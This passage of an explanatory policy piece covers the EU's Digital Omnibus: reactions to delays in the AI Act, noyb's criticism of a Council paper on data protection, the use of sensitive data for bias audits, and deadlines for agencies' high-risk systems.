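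Stan (2026) reports in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that digital-rights groups think the changes go too far, while industry complains that they are too slow. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says that the EU gained time without fixing what she sees as overregulation. If she is right, companies will ask for another delay in 2027.

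Civil society has also responded to a companion proposal on data protection law. In *KI*, the Austrian privacy group noyb accuses the Irish presidency of the EU Council of putting AI companies' profits above fundamental rights in a leaked paper. The Commission's original draft would also have let organisations refuse subject access requests made for reasons other than data protection. An agency could have used this to refuse claimants like those in Rotterdam, by arguing that they wanted the data to prepare a challenge.

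The Omnibus could help audits by letting public bodies use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to look for bias in a wider range of systems when strictly necessary. One example in the law is tools that assess applications for public permits. Agencies will find it harder to claim that privacy rules prevent them from testing for discrimination, although the Omnibus doesn't require them to publish the results.

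The later date also affects systems that agencies haven't introduced yet. The 2024 Act gave public bodies until August 2030 to make high-risk systems already in use comply, unless they significantly changed them first. An agency that introduces a new risk score before December 2027 may therefore not have to register it until August 2030.
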